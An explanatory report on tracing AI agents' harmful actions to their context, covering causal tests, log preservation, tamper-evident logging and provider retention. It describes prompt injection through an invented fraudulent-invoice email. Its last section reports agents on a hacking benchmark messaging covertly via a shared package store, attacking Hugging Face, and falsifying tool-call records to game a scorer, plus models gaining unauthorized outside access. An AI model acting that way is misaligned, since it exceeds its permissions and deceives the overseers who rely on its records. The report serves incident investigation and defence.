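# Tracing an AI agent's harmful action to its earlier context: methods and their value as evidence

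## What it means to trace an agent's action to its context

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, look up records and pay bills. When an agent does harm, say by leaking private data or sending money to a fraudster, investigators want to know which of the things it had read, or which step of its reasoning, led to the action. An attribution is a claim that a particular part of the run contributed to the harmful action, ideally with a measure of how much.

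Work on the problem increased only in 2025 and 2026, as Shah notes in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a tool for re-running failed agents. The main concepts in this work are much older and come from the philosophy and law of causation.

### How an agent run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents follow the same basic pattern. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request into one text, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command to open a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. A single user request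 can set off hundreds of these rounds.

Codex sends the whole history with every call, and that text is the model's only information about the run. The context of an output is the exact text the model received when it produced that output. Each context in a run consists of the previous one plus the model's last output and the tool's reply, until the text grows too long for the model. The harness then replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. After that, an early email can affect the agent only through what the summary kept of it.

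Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought goes back into the context, so each reasoning step is an effect of what came before it and a possible cause of what comes after. In Codex, the user's machine receives the reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. A company can therefore hold a complete record of its agent's run and still be unable to read the full reasoning.

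Outsiders can influence an agent through its tool outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an intended order of authority in which the developer ranks highest, followed by the operator, the user and then the environment, meaning web pages, files and emails. According to Chu, most agents fail to enforce this order because tool outputs usually enter the context without a label showing how far to trust them. This allows prompt injection, where an attacker tries to make the agent act for them by hiding instructions in material it reads.

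A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's run, and investigators must divide it into components before they can assign causes. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five types of component: user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool call and its result as one component. An investigator who combines them cannot later separate, for example, the agent's decision to open an email from the influence of the email's contents.

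### Why the same context can yield different actions

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure then picks one. A different pick early in the reasoning can lead to a different plan and action. Operators can set the sampling "temperature" to zero so that the procedure always picks the most probable token, which in theory removes chance.

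A model given the same prompt often produces different answers, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which the company sent one open-weight model the same short prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. When the company rewrote the relevant routines so that server load no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*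 reports that the effect is worst in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

At a given point in a run, an agent has a baseline rate for each possible action, which is the share of runs continued from that exact context in which it would take that action. A log records only one such run, so it cannot show whether the agent would have done the same in nearly every run or in one in a thousand.

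### The invoice case

In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an office agent to handle its bills. The company has given the agent standing instructions to pay approved invoices, and to have staff phone the supplier before it pays into a new bank account. An employee then asks the agent to pay the outstanding invoices.

The agent reads an email with an invoice attached that appears to come from a regular supplier. The email says that the supplier has changed banks and that the change is already confirmed, gives a new account number, and asks for payment the same day. The agent then searches the company's shared drive for the supplier's name and finds payment notes that repeat these details. A colleague had received the same email that morning and pasted its wording into the notes without checking it.

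In its chain of thought, the agent notes that the two sources agree and concludes that nobody needs to phone. It uses the payment tool to send the money and tells the employee that the invoice is settled, but the supplier never sent an invoice. The payment is the target action, the harmful act whose causes the investigators want to find.

### What happened, what brought it about, and who must answer for it

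An investigator can use the company's logs to establish which tools the agent called, in what order and with what account number, but the logs are much less useful for establishing why. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads an injected instruction, decides to grant a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier, so an investigator who blames the call has found where the harm occurred but not what caused it. In the invoice case, the payment call stands out in the log, but the agent had already committed to paying when it reasoned that two agreeing sources made a phone call unnecessary.

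A claim about what in the context caused the payment is a claim about what the agent would have done in runs that never took place, such as one without the email. No log contains that information, so someone has to infer it or run an experiment.

Tracing an action also requires specifying which aspect of it needs explaining. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single act can have several correct sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel traces back to the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the booking number traces back to the customer's first message. The payment to the fraudster also has several sources. The employee's request explains why the agent was paying invoices, the email supplied the account number, and the shared document may be the main reason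 for the missing phone call. A method that returns one "most important" component for the whole act fails to separate these sources.

Responsibility for the loss depends on permissions, duties and law. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separates influence from authority with the example of a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up Alice's account number with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved such a value from the user's request into a legitimate tool result and changed nothing else. In all 24, a common influence score shifted in the direction that indicates an attack. On average, it shifted further than when they replaced the transfer with one the user had never authorized. Heavy influence from outside material is therefore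 poor evidence of wrongdoing unless investigators also establish what the user had permitted.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law* explains that causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer, for example, can owe compensation for what an employee did. The fraudster, the careless colleague, the wholesaler and the model's developer could each face a claim over the invoice, and an attribution within the run provides only some of the facts needed to decide those claims.

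### But-for causes, contributing causes and overdetermination

A but-for cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. The email is a but-for cause of the payment if the agent would not have paid without the email, with everything else unchanged.

Chance complicates the phrase "would not have paid". *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes a rule for such cases: any step whose inputs stay the same keeps the output it actually had, and any step whose inputs change gets a fresh draw from the model's probabilities. Delete the email, and everything the agent did before opening it stands, while everything afterwards is open again. The result is a rate, which investigators compare with the baseline rate:

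effect of the email = P(payment | full context) − P(payment | context without the email)

If the payment rate without the email is zero, the email is a but-for cause in the strict sense. If the rate is above zero but below the baseline, the email made the payment more likely, and an investigator who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

A contributing cause meets a weaker test than a but-for cause. It is a needed part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome. Every but-for cause meets this definition, but so do some other causes. For example, a person may act on several pieces of advice that together were enough to persuade her, though nobody can say whether she would have decided otherwise without any one of them. Critics object that the definition relies on reliable generalisations about which conditions are enough for which outcomes,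 and that human decision-making offers few. The objection has less force for AI agents, because investigators with the right access can rerun a model many times from roughly the same situation, which they cannot do with a person.

Overdetermination is the case where two causes are present and each was enough alone. The standard illustration is two hunters who fire at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Take away either shot and the victim still dies, so the but-for test clears both hunters. The email and the shared document may stand in just this relation, and removing them one at a time would then make both look harmless. The arrangements differ only in the pattern across several removals:

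| Removed from the context | If only the email mattered | If the agent needed both | If either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email | No payment | No payment | Payment |
| The shared document | Payment | No payment | Payment |
| Both | No payment | No payment | No payment |

With a real agent, "payment" and "no payment" mean high and low rates of payment, and mixed patterns are likely. Still, an investigator who tests components only one at a time cannot distinguish the pattern in the last column from a case where neither text had any influence.

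The same test also fails in a related case, pre-emption. Suppose the agent had paid straight after reading the email and never opened the document. Without the email, it might have searched the drive, found the document and paid anyway. In that case, the email caused the payment, yet removing it would not have prevented it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a remedy from the philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which is to hold some other facts at their actual values while testing a possible cause. If the test holds fixed that the agent never opened the document, removing the email does stop the payment.

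The colleague copied the document's wording from the email. If the fraudster had never written to the company, neither text would have existed and the money would still be in the account, so in the wider world the fraudster's message is clearly a but-for cause. Inside the agent's context, however, the copy works independently of the original, and deleting the email leaves the copy in place. Both findings can be correct, because the first concerns the events that filled the context and the second concerns how the context affected the model.

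Benchmarks tend to simplify this. Chen and colleagues label exactly one primary cause in each trajectory and record the steps that pass on its influence in a separate chain. They argue that an unordered list of causes would make it harder to tell a root cause from the intermediate steps and would make human annotators less consistent. A single label is reasonable for comparing methods, but when two or more causes were each sufficient to produce the action, the annotator has to pick one arbitrarily.

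### Trigger and disposition

Even if experiments show that the agent would not have paid without the two texts, the fault may not lie only with the email. The model may also be at fault, because another model might have read the same texts and asked a member of staff to phone the supplier.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone moves a mouse and the cursor moves, the mouse's movement is the triggering cause. The hardware and the programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply a similar idea to accident investigation. System factors, such as training data, standing instructions and the code around the model, make an agent prone to failures, and contextual factors,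 such as a malicious web page, set them off. Under their framework, an investigation should look for both.

The claims "the email caused it" and "the model is unsafe" rest on different comparisons. Investigators test the first by changing the context while keeping the model, and the second by changing the model while keeping the context. Shah's tool can edit the history at a chosen step or swap in a different model from that step onward. If each change on its own prevents the payment, the email triggered something that this model was disposed to do and the other model was not. The company could address the email by filtering its incoming mail, and the model's disposition by replacing the model or requiring a human signature on every change of bank details.

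Dispositions are harder to establish than triggers. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) argues that a disposition can come and go, even at the moment of the test, and so rejects the simple account on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. On that account, a model is disposed to pay false invoices if it would pay one when it read it. But a model that behaves better when its context looks like a test may refuse the false invoice in every re-run and still be disposed to pay the next one it receives in real use.

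### What each family of methods needs

*DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted memories in agents, divides causal methods into internal and external ones. Internal methods change the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), while external methods change its inputs. Internal methods require the model's weights (its learned parameters), which the developers of most leading models do not release. Other methods analyze only the record, without changing anything.

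| Family of methods | What the investigator does | Logs | Callable model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Looks for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure | Yes | No | No |
| Reading the reasoning and questioning the agent | Studies the chain of thought, or asks the model why it acted | Yes, including the reasoning | Only for questioning | No |
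| Ablation | Removes or masks a component and measures the change in the probability of the target action | Yes, with the exact context | Yes | No |
| Internal signals | Measures attention, gradients or activations while the model processes the context | Yes, with the exact context | Yes, on the investigator's own or the developer's machines | Yes |
| Re-running | Runs the agent many times from a chosen point and counts the outcomes | Yes, with the exact context and the state of the tools | Yes, in the same version | No |

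Some of these requirements can be relaxed. Ablation takes the least compute when investigators can read the probability the model assigns to its own past action, as Qian and colleagues do, but investigators who receive only text can estimate that probability by counting outcomes over many calls. Liu and colleagues don't use the acting model at all. They feed its trajectory to small open-weight models and use the gradients of those models to rank the earlier steps. This supports a weaker claim, because the ranking describes how the action relates to the visible record, not what happened inside the model that acted.

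Every family of methods needs logs, and outsiders often lack even those. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions to today's AI incident databases are voluntary and that entries usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

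## Preserving what the agent saw and did

In the invoice case, the employee's chat window shows a request to pay the outstanding invoices and a reply that the invoice is settled. It does not show the email, the payment notes or the reasoning about the phone call. These passed between the harness, the tools and the model, and investigators can recover them only if a program saved them and nothing has deleted them since. Some of these traces last less than a day.

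### What to capture

The most important item is the context of every model call, exactly as the model received it. A saved list of messages is a poor substitute because the harness may have shortened long tool outputs or compacted older history before sending the text. The provider's server can also change the text. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists context editing, a feature that clears old tool results and reasoning from the history while the server handles a request. If a company saves only its outgoing requests, the one it saved for the harmful action could therefore include an email that the model no longer had in its context. Investigators also need the settings for such features and any compaction summaries.

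They also need the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the exact model version and the sampling settings. A product name is not enough to identify the version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering but kept the same name.

Logs have to include tool inputs and outputs in full. If the wholesaler's log showed only that the agent searched the shared drive and found one document, nobody could see that the document repeated the email's wording. An agent may also keep notes between sessions in memory files. Investigators need a copy of these files from the time of the act, because the agent may rewrite them later.

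The last items to preserve are the agent's permissions and any human approvals. Telemetry (a stream of event records) from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, separates actions that a user approved, actions that a user rejected, and actions that ran automatically under existing permissions. Newer versions also include the verdict of an automated classifier that can allow or deny a call. If a log showed only the word "approved" next to the payment, an investigator could not tell from that entry alone whether the employee, a standing permission or another program had approved it.

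Even when a company has monitoring switched on, it may not record the content of an agent's prompts and tool calls. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that telemetry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, redacts prompts and tool arguments by default. According to the monitoring company Coralogix, logging of raw request and response bodies is also off by default. Under settings like these, the wholesaler would learn that its agent had called a payment tool but not which account number the agent had used.

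### Matching the evidence to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the information that could confirm or exclude them. They consider system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and the authors use the term without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. In the invoice case, the agent made an error of understanding when it treated a copy of the email as independent confirmation.

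They sort the evidence into three kinds. For each kind, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Kind of evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or only their non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters, with timestamps and identifiers |
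| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version; settings such as temperature and random seed | Design and training documents and change logs; after a severe incident, access to the same model version and runtime environment |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

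The agent's own log often lacks the tool information. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screen snapshots that don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only source for some of the missing facts, such as which accounts the agent could use.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters missed the attack, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own or distinguished them and complied anyway. These faults may need different repairs. To determine which occurred, an investigator would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate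 prompts, the reasoning and the outputs.

### What investigators could recover from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, send emails and manage files. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and copied the whole disk after each. They compared successive copies to find which files each action had created or changed, then arranged these traces by the phases of an investigation.

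| Phase | What investigators establish | Main traces in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent characterization | Which model, instructions, tools and permissions the agent had | Configuration file and its backups, persona files, skill definitions |
| Knowledge reconstruction | What information it had accumulated | Daily memory logs, a curated memory file, a user profile |
| Interaction tracing | Who wrote to it, through which channel, and what they could see | Session transcripts, channel settings, attachments |
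| Action reconstruction | What it did and when | Paired tool calls and results, records of scheduled tasks and subagents |
| Attribution analysis | Where each action originated | The traces above, read together |

The session transcripts are the richest source. They contain messages, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned. For models such as Claude and Gemini, that reasoning is a summary. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file, so investigators can still read it.

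The runtime logs are much easier to lose. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours, so someone who restarts the agent two days after an incident, perhaps to see whether it still works, can destroy the logs of that incident. These logs are one of the few places that list the tools the model had available in a given run.

A transcript can mislead a reader about who gave an instruction. An OpenClaw agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, and in the subagent's transcript the parent agent's instructions are labeled "user". An investigator who opens only that file may wrongly blame a person for those instructions.

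In the attribution phase, Gruber and Hilgert trace each action back to a user message, a memory entry, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. They then place the action on a scale that runs from directly instructed by the user, through inferred from an ambiguous request, to autonomously initiated. An action counts as indeterminate if there isn't enough evidence to place it. They describe this step as interpretation, and the invoice case shows why. The employee asked for payment of the outstanding invoices, but nobody at the company told the agent to skip the phone call. The scale also has no place for an action that follows an instruction an outsider planted in an email, since the user didn't give that instruction and calling the action "autonomously initiated" would hide the attacker's role.

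OpenClaw builds the context before each call from persona files, memory, tool descriptions and conversation history, but does not store a copy. This is the finding with the most serious consequences for causal work. A session file sometimes lists which workspace files were included and how many characters each contributed, but the list may describe only the latest state.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest ways to approximate the lost text. Dated configuration backups give the settings for a period. The agent's own read and write operations preserve earlier versions of files, and compaction entries mark where a summary replaced older material. None of these records captures changes the user made to a memory file by hand. The date of a session also matters, because OpenClaw's instructions direct the agent to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start. A session opened a week later would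 load different ones.

Ablation and re-running both require the exact context. If investigators rebuild it from fragments, they are testing how the model responds to a similar text, and they can't be sure that the missing parts made no difference. Gruber and Hilgert examined only files on disk, so they did not test whether a copy of the machine's working memory would have contained the assembled context. They also studied only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. A company can avoid having to rebuild the context by having its harness save every request just before sending it.

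### Making later changes detectable

A log is weak evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Claude Code stores its transcripts on the user's machine as plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. A program running under the user's account, possibly the agent itself, could edit them.

Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable but does not prevent them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The method relies on hash functions, which turn any text into a short string called a hash. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to create a second text with the same hash as the first.

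*aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives a typical recipe. The logging program numbers each entry and computes its hash from the previous entry's hash, the number and the content:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. For the invoice case, a log with three entries might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

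| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the supplier's email | 0000 | 9f2c |
| 2 | Agent reads the payment notes | 9f2c | 41be |
| 3 | Agent pays the new account | 41be | d07a |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the payment notes and rewrites entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash now gets, say, 7c15 instead of 41be. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with 7c15, entry 3 still contains 41be as its previous hash, and the chain breaks there. But the employee can also put 7c15 in entry 3 and recompute its hash, which makes the whole chain consistent again. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain of two entries.

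To detect a full rewrite, an auditor needs a copy of the last hash, d07a, from somewhere the employee can't reach. The company can send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time and never sees the content. The signed timestamp proves that the chain ending in d07a existed by that time. Until an entry is covered by a timestamp, someone can still rewrite it undetected, so a company that gets one timestamp a day leaves its newest entries unprotected for up to a day.

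The log itself should be kept in storage the agent can't write to. Otherwise, an agent with broad access to a machine can delete its own record, and a broken chain would reveal the deletion but not restore the text. Moving the log to another of the company's servers solves that problem, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

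A valid chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the timestamp, but not that they were true when the program wrote them or that it recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system of this type, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In a test reported in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the recorder's location mattered more than the cryptography. The test included 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

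### How long providers keep their copies

The model's provider may have its own copy of what the agent sent and received. That copy is valuable because the company that ran the agent can't edit it, but the provider usually deletes it within weeks. The main retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data-control pages of OpenAI and Google as they stood in November 2026, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* as it stood in February.

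| Service | What the provider keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API in general | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, "Covered Models" (Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors) | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged content | Inputs and outputs; safety scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
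| OpenAI, API in general | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Stored responses | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, agents endpoint | Saved state of the agent | Until the customer deletes it |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google, most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts that safety classifiers flag, for customers on standard terms | Up to 90 days |
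| Google, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Data kept for "up to 30 days" may be deleted sooner. Anthropic states that it does not retain conversation content by default for models outside the covered group. Claude Code also deletes its local transcripts from users' machines after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

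Many business customers want the provider to keep nothing. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies for these agreements. They also recommend keeping logs for longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. There are also serious reasons not to keep everything, since complete logs contain personal data, business secrets and sometimes passwords.

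The conflict grew on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic began requiring that data from its most capable models be retained for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. It argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under rules about who may see their data, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies in regulated industries found the requirement difficult to accept. In September the company announced an alternative in which automated monitoring continues but the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system in August and told customers that they could investigate alerts using the information in their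 own systems.

Such arrangements protect privacy and still leave a record, but the record belongs to the company that ran the agent. After an incident like the false invoice, that company may hold the only full copy of the evidence while defending itself against a claim, which gives outsiders more reason to ask for timestamps from an independent service.

Privacy rules can also require a company to delete material from a log that it wants to keep verifiable. The system in *aiAuthZ* computes its hashes from digests of the content, so the operator can make the encrypted text unrecoverable without breaking the hash chain. Investigators can still prove that the agent made a payment and when, but they can no longer read the text that led to it.

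### The first day

Investigators should first secure the evidence that will disappear soonest, and they should check the effect of any settings change before making it. According to Anthropic, when an administrator on Claude's enterprise plan saves a shorter retention period, all data older than that period is immediately scheduled for permanent deletion. A legal duty to keep data overrides the normal deletion periods at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but a court order or preservation request has to reach the provider before those periods run out.

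| What to do | What is lost otherwise |
|---|---|
| Cut the agent's access to money, messages and files, without restarting or updating it | Old logs and temporary files that a restart clears; memory files that a running agent overwrites |
| Copy the machine's disk and, if possible, its working memory | Deleted sessions, subagent transcripts, configuration backups and perhaps the assembled context |
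| Suspend automatic deletion of transcripts and logs | Earlier runs that would show whether the agent had behaved this way before |
| Save every model request and response, with compaction summaries and context-editing settings | The exact context, so that ablation and re-running have to use an approximation |
| Record the system prompt, tool descriptions, model version and sampling settings | The means to tell whether a different result in a re-run comes from the investigator's change or from a different setup |
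| Export full tool inputs and outputs, and the state of the email account, shared drive and payment system | The origin of details such as the account number, and the surroundings needed to repeat the run |
| Copy memory files with their dates | Evidence of what the agent carried over from earlier sessions |
| Save permissions and approval records, including who or what approved each action | The difference between an act that a person authorized and one that ran automatically |
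| Keep the reasoning as the provider returned it, including encrypted blocks | Any later chance of having the provider decrypt it |
| Ask the provider to preserve its own copy | A record that the company running the agent could not have edited |
| Hash all the copies and have an outside service timestamp the hashes | Proof that nobody has changed the evidence since the first day |

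## Checking the record for gaps and falsification

Investigators have to check the evidence for gaps and false entries even if it has been hashed and timestamped, because those steps do not make it complete or true. If an email is missing, they may not find the real cause of a payment, and a false tool output can mislead them about what an agent did.

The most detailed public example of such checks followed an attack in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how far they could trust the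 records.

### The attack and the limits of the inquiry

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. By its authors' estimate, 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

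The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 30 and August 16. They had a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

OpenAI chose the period to investigate, June 26 to July 13, and OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including the order of the key actions, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. The researchers could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The dates also excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later stages of an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

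OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

### Estimating what was missing

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody could tell from these transcripts alone how many others the search had missed. The message board provided a check because a different system had recorded it. Every message had an author, so in a complete set of transcripts each message would match an action by some agent.

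On the second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for each one's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the author for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much larger set of transcripts by searching for every agent that had used the board during the incident.

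On the third visit, the researchers drew another 100 messages from all those sent between July 7 and 13 that were not file fragments. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more. Some of these six were sent after the author's transcript had broken off. Others were sent during a stretch that disappeared when the author's container (the isolated environment it ran in) was reset to an earlier state. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it saw its own messages on the board but did not remember sending them.

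Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was only 100, the 93 matches are compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%, by the standard calculation.

The test also measures coverage of only this one board. Agents exchanged some messages and files elsewhere, and an agent that never touched the board could not appear in the sample. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but had no transcripts from those last days. They also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between June 26 and July 6.

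The larger set changed how the researchers understood the incident. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in some joint project. It was actually an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organized much of the work. The researchers traced assignments from one agent to the next and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this organizer. To learn why one agent acted, an investigator may therefore need the transcripts of several others.

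Anthropic had a similar problem with a search of its own records. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had used AI agents to speed up the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

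Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Recovering known cases is a useful test of a search, but there were only four, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

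### Putting the actions in order

A message can influence an agent only after someone has posted it, so investigators who trace causes between agents need to know when each action happened. The Hugging Face transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed the action times from moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date.

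Between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long:

time of step n = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, and n₁ and n₂ are the steps at which the agent received them. If an agent receives the time 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 60, the estimate for step 50 is 10:15. If one slow tool call took 25 of those 30 minutes, that estimate is off by about twelve minutes.

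To test the method, the researchers hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbors and compared the two. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so most of these trials had a close neighbor to work from. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The ten times the researchers had read from tool outputs were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated, to within a few minutes.

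The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on July 11 after others had posted a working method. They are less reliable for ordering events that were close together. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call shortly before another agent shared a technique on the board. Those agents may have worked out their own methods, or the reconstructed times may be wrong.

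### Falsified tool calls

The agents had a reason to tamper with their own transcripts. They had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read each transcript to check that the agent had used the specified flaw. OpenAI was not running such a check. At least 20% of the agents in the set expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted other kinds of interference with the scorer, were around 50%. Wherever the researchers saw agents give a reason for altering a transcript, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

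Some of the agents succeeded in falsifying the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool calls whose recorded command or output differs from what happened. The researchers' first search for deception missed these. They found examples on the third visit, while following up an earlier search, and then searched every transcript for falsified tool calls.

The examples of falsification that were found were easy to recognize. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word returned another, and the agent noted in its chain of thought that the falsification had worked. Agents also discussed their results on the board. Their reasoning was still informative because they do not seem to have manipulated it to fool the scorer. A search for agents planning to do so found no evidence of it.

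The figure of 96 is a minimum, since the dedicated search missed some falsifications that the researchers already knew about. Every case they found was a small test. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but skillful tampering might leave no visible sign. They doubt that it occurred, mainly because they would also expect to see attempts of intermediate skill. They also found no agent that had changed earlier entries in its transcript. Agents did edit log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism.

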